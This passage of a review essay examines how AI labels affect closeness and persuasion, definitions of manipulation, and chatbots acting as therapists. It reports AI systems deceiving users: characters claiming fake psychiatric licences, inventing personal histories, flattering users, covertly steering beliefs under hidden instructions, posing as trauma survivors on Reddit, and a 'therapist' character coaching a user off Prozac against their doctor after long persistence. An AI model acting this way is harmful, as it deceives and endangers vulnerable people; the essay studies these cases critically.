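The main contrary result comes from a dating experiment, *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026). Participants in Germany and Canada answered ten personal questions and then read the answers of their supposed "perfect match". Half were told that the match was a person and half that it was an AI, but ChatGPT had written all the answers. Among the 307 people in the analysis, the label had no significant effect on closeness or romantic interest. People who liked the answers more felt closer to their match, and participants told that their match was an AI liked its answers more when it seemed natural, conscious and lifelike.

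The detailed figures in the preprint *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025) make the disagreement with Kleinert and colleagues look smaller. Average closeness, on a scale with seven pictures of circles, was 4.11 for a "human" match and 3.85 for an "AI" one. Szczuka and colleagues tested this difference after adjusting for how much each participant had liked the answers. But the label may have affected liking too, since participants rated the same answers 5.39 under the human label and 5.09 under the AI label. In their analysis, one extra point of liking went with almost exactly one extra point of closeness, so a drop of 0.30 in liking would lower closeness by about 0.30, enough to account for the whole observed gap of 0.26. If the AI label makes people feel less close by making them like the answers less, adjusting for liking removes that effect from the comparison.

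Without the adjustment, the gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation, and chance could explain it. It could also be a real effect of the size that Kleinert and colleagues found, because an experiment with 307 people would detect an effect that small only slightly more than half the time. The conclusion that human-likeness matters and the stated source does not is also too simple, since participants judged the same answers less natural and less lifelike when they believed an AI had written them.

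The exclusions in Szczuka and colleagues' study still lend some support to its contrary result. They dropped 192 of the 543 people they had recruited because these participants misremembered or disbelieved what they had been told about their match. Some of them probably judged the match by the text instead of the label. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how labels affect people's judgement of arguments, found that some readers of comments labelled "human" suspected an AI because the writing was so polished, while some readers of comments labelled "AI" suspected a person because of typos and emotional language. If the same happened with the dating profiles, the exclusions removed people who found the "human" match mechanical and people who found the "AI" match convincing. Removing them should have widened the gap between the two groups, but it stayed small.

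The two experiments also differed in whether the label could affect how much effort participants put into their answers. In the dating study, participants wrote their answers before they learned what their match was, then read a finished profile and expected no reply. In the Fast Friends experiment, participants knew the label from the start and wrote every answer to someone they believed was waiting for it. If an AI label lowers closeness partly because people put less into the conversation, it should matter less to someone who only reads. Nobody has yet tested this directly, for instance by showing some participants the label before they write and others after.

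The label seems to affect persuasion less than it affects closeness. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policies moved readers' views by nearly ten points on a 100-point scale. Readers who believed a person had written the message moved about one point further than those who believed an AI had, and the difference was not significant. This matters for rules that rely on disclosure. At least nine in ten readers believed the label, so disbelief cannot explain the result. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) likewise found no difference in conversations about personal decisions. The 266 people who knew their partner was an AI shifted their decisions as much as the 254 whose partner was supposedly human, and trusted it about as much. However, the model was instructed to write like a human for the second group, so the wording differed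 as well as the label.

The label affects feelings of closeness and of being heard more consistently than it affects opinions, though this comparison is between separate studies with different participants and measures. The reason may be that an argument about a policy is no weaker when it comes from a machine, while people value a friend partly because the friend cares about them. Still, participants in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found a chat partner labelled as an AI less neutral, and more of a threat to their freedom, than one labelled as human.

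These findings don't show that people who feel closer to a partner will do what it asks. Kleinert and colleagues tried to measure trust with a game for real money, but they left it out of their analysis because nearly half of the participants handed over the maximum, which made it impossible to distinguish between the groups. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a seven-day experiment, comes closer to measuring trust and compliance in a relationship where people don't know their partner is an AI.

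### Choosing a person and preferring the AI's reply

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, Wenger and colleagues let participants choose whom to deal with. Participants imagined a painful situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep, and then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were truthful, as people had written the replies in the first deck and ChatGPT those in the second. Participants then rated the reply they had drawn. In the fourth study, participants described events from their own lives, and the researchers got new replies to these from the source each participant had chosen.

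| Study | Participants | Situations | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | Imagined | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Imagined | 58% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined, with human replies selected for quality | 62% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 adults online | Their own | 58% | 0.26 |

The last column gives the AI's lead in points on an agreement scale. In the first study, people rated the overall quality of the reply, and in the others they rated how comforted, cared for and validated it made them feel. In every study, people chose a human more often than not but rated the AI's replies higher. The preference for a human was modest, since 50% would mean indifference, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time.

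Because the labels were truthful, the author and the label always changed together, so the ratings can't isolate the label's effect. They show only that the AI's better wording outweighed any penalty from its label. Participants also rated the AI only when they had chosen it, and they may have chosen it on occasions that suited it. The AI's lead shrank considerably against carefully selected human replies. The humans were strangers, so the studies didn't test whether ChatGPT would comfort someone better than her sister would.

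One reason to want a human reply is that the writer's effort shows that the recipient matters. Participants gave higher ratings to replies they thought had taken more effort, and in two of the four studies this link was clearly stronger for human replies than for the AI's. But they believed that the AI had put in more effort than the people had. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may not have considered that a reply takes an AI no effort.

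People may choose a human but rate AI replies more highly partly because they make the choice before reading the reply. Wenger's participants picked a source before seeing its reply. In the first three studies they could draw on replies they had received earlier, but in the fourth they made all their choices before reading any. Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed people two replies side by side, one by ChatGPT and one by a trained crisis line responder, and asked which was better. Readers picked ChatGPT's reply 74% of the time when they did not know who had written each reply, and 62% of the time when they knew. A client who would have asked for a person but unknowingly gets an AI may therefore rate the conversation highly, and the operator could mistake that rating for evidence that she would have agreed to talk to an AI.

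## When influence in a trusted role becomes manipulation

An AI in a trusted role will influence people, because influencing people is much of the job of a therapist, recruiter or colleague. A patient may hope that her therapist will change her mind. Whether the influence wrongs her depends on how it works, and "persuade", "deceive" and "manipulate" overlap too much in everyday use to separate wrongful influence from acceptable influence.

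### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion, in the strict sense, is influencing someone by offering reasons that she can evaluate. Deception, as before, means causing a false belief. Manipulation means exploiting a weakness in someone's deliberation instead of giving her such reasons. The weakness may be shared by nearly everyone, such as a reluctance to go against the crowd, or particular to her, such as a dread of being alone.

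Persuasion, deception and manipulation can each occur without the other two. A recruiter who truthfully describes a job's pay and hours, and gives the candidate time to think, is only persuading. Humphrys's chat program deceived a stranger in 1989 about what it was, but nobody had set it up to influence his decisions. An openly labelled AI health coach could manipulate a user without saying anything false. It might wait until she cannot sleep, remind her that her father died at her age, and then show her the price of a supplement. The reminder is true but has no bearing on whether the supplement works.

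Researchers who run experiments usually define "persuasion" more loosely, as any change in attitude after a message or conversation. An AI that scores high on such a measure may have given people good reasons, lied to them or played on their fears.

### Two accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily notice it by asking themselves what was affecting their choice. Coercion is different because a person who is threatened knows about the threat.

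Susser and colleagues count deception as a kind of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly. Their example is a person who gets a partner to clean the house by pretending that the partner's mother is coming to visit. Under the narrower definition given above, this lie is deception but not manipulation, because the partner reasons well from a false premise. Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation always does some harm, even when it steers people towards their own goals, because it damages their decision-making. They accept that a benefit can outweigh this harm, as when manipulating someone is the only way to save their life.

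Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that this account equates being manipulated with losing autonomy. They argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to show it by experiment. The objection does not refute the definition of hidden influence, but it weakens the claim that such influence is always harmful.

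*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines deception and manipulation only by their effects. Under its definitions, an AI's statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney leaves out intent because philosophers disagree about whether current AI systems have any, and because a system that talks people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whether or not it has intentions. He also wants a test that somebody could run, by giving people the information and the time and seeing what they conclude.

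One objection to Tarsney's definition is that it covers too much. An AI that makes an innocent mistake about a timetable and talks a traveller out of the correct departure time would count as deceiving him. Tarsney broadens the terms on purpose because he thinks AI should meet stricter standards than people do. But "deceptive" then no longer separates a system that makes mistakes from one built to mislead, and the two need different remedies. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, keeps closer to ordinary usage by requiring that a deceiver produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals.

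### Three test cases

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Semi-ideal conditions (Tarsney) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice from an AI believed to be human | Manipulation if the false belief is what moves him | Deceptive about the adviser, but not manipulative if he would endorse the choice anyway |
| A disclosed AI that flatters | Manipulation if someone intends it and she does not see it working | Deceptive or manipulative if it leads her to a belief or choice she would otherwise reject |
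| A disclosed AI with a hidden sponsor | Manipulation, even if the sponsor's product is the best one | Manipulative only if she would have chosen differently with the facts |

Suppose a man in debt writes to an online adviser called Claire, not knowing that she is a language model. Claire tells him to pay off the loan with the highest interest rate first and shows him the sums. If the sums convince him, his false belief about Claire doesn't affect his decision, and she has persuaded him without manipulating him. If he follows the advice because he thinks a kind woman has taken trouble over his case, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation. Tarsney would not, since the man would endorse the same choice with all the facts. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) goes further, holding that deception always circumvents a person's rational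 decision-making. That seems too strong if the sums convinced him. But he may also have told Claire about his gambling, which he would never have told a company's software, and on Tarsney's test that choice was manipulated.

A disclosed AI that flatters is harder to classify on Susser and colleagues' account. A woman might ask a chatbot about her plan to open a café and be told that she has a rare instinct for business. If she recognises this as flattery and discounts it, the attempt to manipulate her has failed. If she doesn't, their account counts it as manipulation only if someone intended it, and possibly nobody did. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, point out that manipulative behaviour can also arise as a by-product of training, and they cite work in which training models to be warmer made them more inclined to agree with users. Unintended flattery is easier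 to classify on Tarsney's account. The praise was manipulative, whether or not anyone intended it, if it led her to put her savings into a café that she would have decided against after a week studying the figures.

The two accounts disagree when advice with a hidden sponsor turns out well. Suppose the AI careers adviser favours the vacancies of the firm paying for it, and the firm's job happens to suit the user best. For Susser and colleagues, the adviser still manipulates her, because its influence is covert and exploits her trust. By Tarsney's test it does not, though it has deceived her if she believes the advice is impartial. Susser and colleagues' account is the better guide here, because a user who learns about the sponsor has grounds for complaint whether or not the job was right for her. Tarsney's account is better at identifying the harm done by flattery that nobody planned. Neither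 definition covers every case, so it is worth asking both whether someone hid the influence and whether the user would stand by her choice.

### What a role adds to influence

Strangers on the internet can also flatter people or hide a sponsor. To see what a trusted role adds, suppose the careers adviser talks to the same woman every week, and a company that sells training courses secretly funds the adviser.

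The role first allows the adviser to ask private questions, such as why she left her last job, which would be rude from a salesman. She answers that she froze during a presentation and that she worries about being too old. The adviser now knows her weak points, in her own words. Advertisers have had to infer such weaknesses from people's online behaviour. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure.

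Because she comes back every week, the adviser can also wait to mention the course until the day she reports a rejection. Susser and colleagues give a similar example, in which a psychiatrist's advertisements reach people suspected of having depression only at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. With repeated use, people also stop paying attention to a technology and see only what they are doing with it.

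She also assumes the adviser means well. An adviser is supposed to be on her side, so she doesn't look for another motive, and the company can keep its influence hidden by saying nothing. Finally, the adviser has the authority to recommend. When it tells her she needs a certificate in public speaking, she takes this as a professional judgement about herself, and she is less likely to compare prices than if she had seen an advertisement for the same course.

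Experiments have so far tested only parts of this argument about how such influence could work. They provide decent evidence that an AI with a hidden aim can steer people, but very little on whether confiding in it and talking to it repeatedly strengthen the effect.

### A hidden incentive in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of hidden purposes in an experiment with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who knew they were talking to an AI. Each picked an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again.

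Shen and colleagues varied the model's secret instructions. Some participants got a model with a harmful aim, such as making the user depend on it, extracting needless personal details or promoting sponsored products. Others got a model with a prosocial aim, such as encouraging the user to seek support from friends. Both kinds of model were told to hide their aim, and at each turn they could use one of three tactics drawn at random from a set that included guilt, flattery and false scarcity. A third group got a model instructed to be neutral. For half the participants in each group, the model also received a profile of their personality, values and circumstances. The table shows how many points participants' beliefs moved on average. In the groups where the model had a hidden aim, positive numbers mean movement towards it.

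| Model's instructions | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden aim | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial hidden aim | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| Neutral advice | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The harmful aims moved people by about ten points, while the prosocial ones hardly moved them. The signs in the second row are doubtful, because the paper's average for all four hidden-aim groups (5.8) fits only if the prosocial shifts were towards the aim. Reversing those signs would reduce the gap between harmful and prosocial aims from about 11.6 points to a still substantial 8.5. The gap doesn't show that harmful aims are inherently more persuasive. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people already agreed with the prosocial statements and had little room to move.

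The profile made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowing someone's weak points gives an AI much more influence. The profile consisted of personality scores from a questionnaire, which is not the same as knowing that a woman froze during a presentation. The exchange also took place in one session, with a partner that had no history with the participant.

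The experiment cannot show that the model was effective because it hid its aim, since no group was told about the aim beforehand. It also cannot separate the effect of the aim from that of the tactics, because it compared a model that had both with one that had neither. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a covert incentive alone steered people nearly as well as one backed by explicit psychological tactics, so the tactics may matter less than expected. They measured stated beliefs on subjects they had kept fairly harmless, and did not check whether anyone later bought the product or gave up the data.

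### What users notice

Users could often discount manipulation if they spotted it as it happened, but some forms seem hard to spot. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral chatbot reply. Participants readily objected to replies that broke a strong social norm, such as those that claimed professional authority or slipped into sexual role-play. They also noticed commercial bias, prying questions, overconfidence and agreement without grounds. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for the way chatbots normally talk, especially when concentrating on a task or doubting their own judgement.

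Most participants resisted tactics they saw as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred them because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants disagreed about whether the company, the model or the users themselves were responsible. The study had too few participants to show how often users miss cues, but it can show which kinds they miss. Its participants also saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, which users of a companion app would not see.

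*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) borrows the term "banal deception" from the media scholar Simone Natale for influence of this quiet and familiar kind, in which users take some part. It is hard to reconcile with the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, because the flattery is visible on the screen. The flattery is hidden only in that the user doesn't think of it as influencing her.

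### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In the best-known test of concealed AI in invented roles, researchers at the University of Zurich posted about 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025 without the participants' knowledge. On this Reddit forum, people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as people, and in some comments the AI claimed an identity that gave it special standing, such as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. For some comments, a second model inferred the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person who had posted the opinion from their earlier posts, so that the AI could tailor its reply.

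The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that tailored comments earned a delta 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%. The personal information therefore seems to have added almost nothing, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. Comments from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments earned a delta 9% of the time. The rate for ordinary users' comments was about 3%, so the researchers claimed that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

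These figures cannot show that the invented identities made the comments persuasive. To test this, the researchers needed to post the same arguments with the identity, without it, and with a label saying that an AI wrote them. They had no disclosed-AI group, and the ordinary users in the comparison differed from the AI accounts in many ways, such as choosing which posts to answer and sometimes writing only a single line. The small effect of labels on policy messages suggests that a well-argued comment by a labelled AI might have earned as many deltas. The researchers also withdrew their plan to publish, so the draft did not go through peer review. The users were deceived, but it remains unknown whether the false identities manipulated them or the arguments persuaded them.

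The researchers replied to their critics that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but said the danger of AI persuasion was important enough to justify it. They also said that a realistic test required people who did not know about it. This is a serious argument, because people who know they are in an experiment may read more warily than usual.

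Critics objected mainly that the users had never consented. The users had come to the forum to argue with people, and some had replied to what they took to be a survivor's or a counsellor's own experience. The moderators also disputed that the method was necessary, since OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's archived posts without experimenting on its members. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, and the university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reading each comment for harmful content did not answer the objection about consent, because readers who trust even a gentle and accurate comment from a trauma counsellor who does not exist still do so under false pretences.

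### AI against expert persuaders

An AI may be unusually persuasive even without an invented identity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares AI systems with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typed with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The table shows each group's effect on the ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and the AI's lead over that group.

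| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the subjects, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI.

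The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Groups that made more claims persuaded people more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

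It is unclear whether this is persuasion in the strict sense. Each claim may give the reader another reason to consider, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to her. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That would be closer to manipulation, because it relies on readers not having time to assess 37 claims in fifteen minutes. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Tarsney's test could help if researchers gave participants the corrected facts and several hours to consider them, then asked for their views again.

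The fourth experiment measured compliance by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. A pound that participants had only just been promised is easy to give away, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do with their savings.

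Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which chance could explain. They also gave participants a new opportunity to donate and found no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders. But all the persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to, and the experiments did not test whether further conversations, which a companion or colleague could start the next day, would sustain or increase the effect.

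## AI as therapist

The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments talked to each stranger once, whereas a therapist may see the same client every week for a year. The client comes because she wants someone to change how she thinks or feels, and four protections in the therapist's role make it reasonable for her to let a stranger do this. A public licensing board has checked his training and can stop him from practising. He must keep what she tells him confidential, with narrow exceptions such as a danger to life. His duty of care requires him to assess her properly, act if she is at risk and answer for negligence. He is also supposed to challenge her, because a person who is ill may badly want something that will make her worse.

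A chatbot has no licence and owes no professional duty of confidence. Bereaved families have asked American courts to decide whether chatbot makers owe users a duty of care. A chatbot also can't assess a client as a clinician would, because it has only her typed words to go on, not how she looks, moves and sounds. But developers could in principle train a model to challenge clients, since that depends entirely on what the chatbot writes.

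### Invented credentials

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with AI characters created by users. An investigator for the state of Pennsylvania opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes their conversation. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked if she could judge whether medication would help, she replied that this was within her remit as a doctor. She also claimed to have a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration in Britain. He asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, and she said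 yes and gave him a number that was not a valid medical licence number in the state.

A language model playing a psychiatrist is likely to produce a licence number even if nobody wrote one into the character, because real psychiatrists have licence numbers to give when patients ask. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes a reporter's conversations in 2025 with therapist characters on Instagram, some of which the reporter had made. Most of the characters claimed to have degrees, licence numbers and even private practices. One offered to guide the reporter through checking its number with a licensing board. The offer makes the claim more convincing, although any client who accepted it would have discovered that the number was false.

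Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April 2026. This figure doesn't show how many people talked to her or how many believed she was a doctor. Some were surely playing along, and the investigator was testing her. On 1 May, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind the site, under the state's Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence. The state does not have to prove that Emilie fooled anyone, and the act allows it to seek an injunction without showing that anybody came to harm.

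Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit, but a spokesperson said that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers saying so. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that a user who knows a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a good defense against a user who sued over bad advice, but it is weaker against a licensing board, which doesn't need to show that anyone relied on the chatbot. The board's difficulty is showing that a fictional doctor can practise medicine and, if so, that the company is responsible for it.

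Users create the characters, so the company may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Jordan Cohen, a healthcare lawyer interviewed for TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*, expects the company to try this defense but doubts that courts will give it broad protection. A company that trains the model and writes its instructions does more than host users' content.

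Pennsylvania asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. The suit was still pending in August, when Nath, Quinn and Humphries (2026) discussed it in *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but American law exempts suits by governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so the filing does not by itself stop Pennsylvania's suit.

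### Five characters and a prescription for Prozac

A false licence matters most if the advice is bad. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) report how two American consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested the advice given by five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. One researcher held a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character, posing as an adult with anxiety and depression who took the antidepressant Prozac and was unhappy with both the drug and their psychiatrist. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or bring the depression back.

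At first the characters advised against stopping the drug without a doctor's help, but two eventually supplied a plan for coming off it. The table shows one of these conversations, with message numbers calculated from the intervals Hengesbach and Winters give.

| Message | The user | The "therapist" |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Wonders about stopping the pills | Asks about side effects and whether the doctor knows |
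| 63 | Wants to stop and go back to how things were | Praises the user's bravery and honesty |
| 68 | Asks if this is a good idea | Warns of withdrawal and recommends tapering under a doctor |
| 97 | Asks how to taper | Suggests going from 20 mg to 16, 12 and then 10, with about a week at each dose |
| 108 | Asks if this is the right decision | Says yes |
| 115 | Reports that the psychiatrist thinks Prozac is helping | Suggests forgetting the professional advice for a moment |
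| 120 | Asks what to do | Recommends trusting one's instincts over the doctor |

The character offered the plan without knowing the user's dose ("If you were on 20 mg"). The other character that provided a plan, a psychiatrist, took longer to do so. It was still sending the user back to a real doctor after 90 messages and began helping them stop the medication at around message 149. Both characters would have passed a safety test that ended after 20 messages.

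OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, probably because after a hundred messages of sympathy for a patient who hates her pills, the most likely next message is more sympathy. The conversation in the table did not follow this pattern steadily, though, since the clearest warning came after the first burst of praise.

In this small test, one person had one conversation with each character, using a story that pushed towards stopping the drug, and nobody put the same story to human therapists. The test can't show how often such advice occurs, but it does show that widely used characters could oppose a patient's doctor if the user persisted, without any trick or special prompt. All five also flattered the user at some point. Hengesbach and Winters suspect that companies have little reason to fix this, because people come back to a chatbot that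 agrees with them.

One character also wrote that it had "been there too", on a medication that everyone had called right but that didn't seem to fit. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, people felt closer to partners who disclosed more about themselves, and this character disclosed an invented illness. A human therapist who made up a history of depression to win a client's trust would be deceiving them. A notice below the text box told users that they were chatting with an AI and should treat its words as fiction. A second notice, that the character was not a licensed professional, disappeared once the conversation began. One of the five characters introduced itself on its profile as "a licensed therapist".

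### Human therapists who secretly use ChatGPT

A client with a licensed human therapist may still be getting a chatbot's advice. *Therapists are secretly using ChatGPT. Clients are triggered* (Laurie Clarke, *MIT Technology Review*, September 2025) includes interviews with clients who had found this out. One client, a man in Los Angeles, suggested turning off the cameras during a video session because the connection was poor, and his therapist shared his own screen by mistake. The client then watched him type what he was hearing into ChatGPT and pick from its answers. For the rest of the session, the client read the suggestions before the therapist voiced them and went along by offering the same insights himself. When he raised it at their next session, the therapist cried and explained that he had felt they were stuck and had looked for help elsewhere.

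Another client wrote to her therapist after her dog died. The reply was kind and consoling, but it began with a line from the chatbot offering a more human and heartfelt version. The therapist told her client that she had never had a pet and had not known what to say. The client had gone into therapy partly because she found it hard to trust people, and the discovery damaged her trust in the therapist.

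Neither client's main complaint was bad advice. The message about the dog comforted the woman who received it until she saw where it came from. She then stopped believing that her therapist had thought about her and found something to say. The man was no longer confident that the judgement he was paying for was his therapist's own. He could also reasonably worry about his privacy, since his words had gone to a company he had never agreed to share them with.

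Both clients found out by accident. Readers in the study by Hatch and colleagues could barely distinguish ChatGPT's replies from therapists', so a client of a more careful therapist would probably never know. The known cases therefore involve careless therapists and don't show how common the practice is. In Pennsylvania, the task force that investigates chatbots also examines whether licensed professionals are using AI companion technologies inappropriately, according to Governor Shapiro's office.

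Some therapists use AI openly, most often to record a session and draft the notes. A client who has agreed to this knows that software is recording her. The software does only the paperwork, and the therapist still decides what to say to her, which is the part she came for. There is still a privacy risk, because a company receives the recording. American health providers are supposed to limit that risk by signing a contract with the software company that requires it to protect patients' data under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A therapist who pastes a client's words into an ordinary ChatGPT account has no such contract. Clients may also object to some uses of AI even when they are told about them. If a therapist told his client that ChatGPT suggests his replies, she would no longer be deceived, but she might well find another therapist.

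### People who knowingly choose a chatbot

Many more people skip the therapist and knowingly talk to a chatbot, with good reason. Chatbots are free or cheap and available at any hour, while one expert cited by Hengesbach and Winters estimates that the United States has about 1,600 people with anxiety or depression for every available provider. Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way depend heavily on the question researchers ask. In a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, about a third of adults had consulted a chatbot about their physical or mental health in the past year, but the poll result combines the two. The British government's AI Security Institute found that about a third of people in the United Kingdom had used AI for emotional support, which is broader than therapy.

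Two other estimates seem to conflict, but both could be right. Jewish World Review's *AI for therapy* cites a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* study in which therapy and companionship were the top reasons for using AI, and OpenAI research that found only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and similar personal matters. A woman who asks ChatGPT for help with forty emails a week and talks to it once about her panic attacks may value that one conversation most, even though it accounts for few of her messages. More than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even 2% of messages is a great deal of personal conversation.

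These users know they are talking to an AI, but they can forget it. In Santa Clara University's *Can AI Really Care*, a psychologist who studied Reddit posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist observes that people sometimes slip into thinking a real person is talking to them.

The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from Therabot, which a Dartmouth College team built for mental health treatment and trained on conversations modelled on established therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Depression scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. Anxiety and eating concerns also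 improved more with Therabot.

This is a substantial benefit, but the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list. It can't show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist, or how much of the improvement came from its methods rather than from having something responsive to write to each day. Participants rated their own symptoms and knew which group they were in. Staff also read Therabot's messages and contacted participants when a reply was inappropriate or someone seemed to be at risk. Nobody does that for people who use ChatGPT or Character.AI, so the result does not apply to the products most people use.

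A trial of this size would also miss rare harms, so Therabot's good average result is compatible with very bad outcomes for a few people. Even if none of the 106 people treated suffered a particular harm, the true risk could be as high as about 3 in 106, or 2.8%, the approximate upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If the real risk of a disastrous conversation were one in 10,000, the trial would almost certainly record none, but there would be about a hundred among a million users.

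Researchers have found chatbot replies that could plausibly lead to such outcomes. PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026) summarises work at Stanford University in which chatbots showed more stigma towards conditions such as schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, and answered a question about bridge heights because they failed to recognise a hint of suicide. Researchers at Brown University found that chatbots reinforced users' false beliefs and gave everyone much the same advice. These studies show that the replies were poor by professional standards, but they did not follow patients to see what happened afterwards, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

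Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT harmed people who used it. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework, drew out his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from talking to his family and helped him plan his death. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed later that year. In one, Hannah Madden, aged 32, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her delusions, including the belief that she was not human, before she entered psychiatric care involuntarily.

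In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle five lawsuits brought by the families of users, including two teenagers who had died by suicide. The parties did not immediately publish the terms, and the settlement does not establish whether the allegations were true. Kentucky's lawsuit against the company continues. According to UA.News' *Kentucky files unredacted lawsuit against Character.AI*, the state's unredacted complaint includes chats in which characters allegedly advised users to starve or hurt themselves, but it is unclear how those chats came about.

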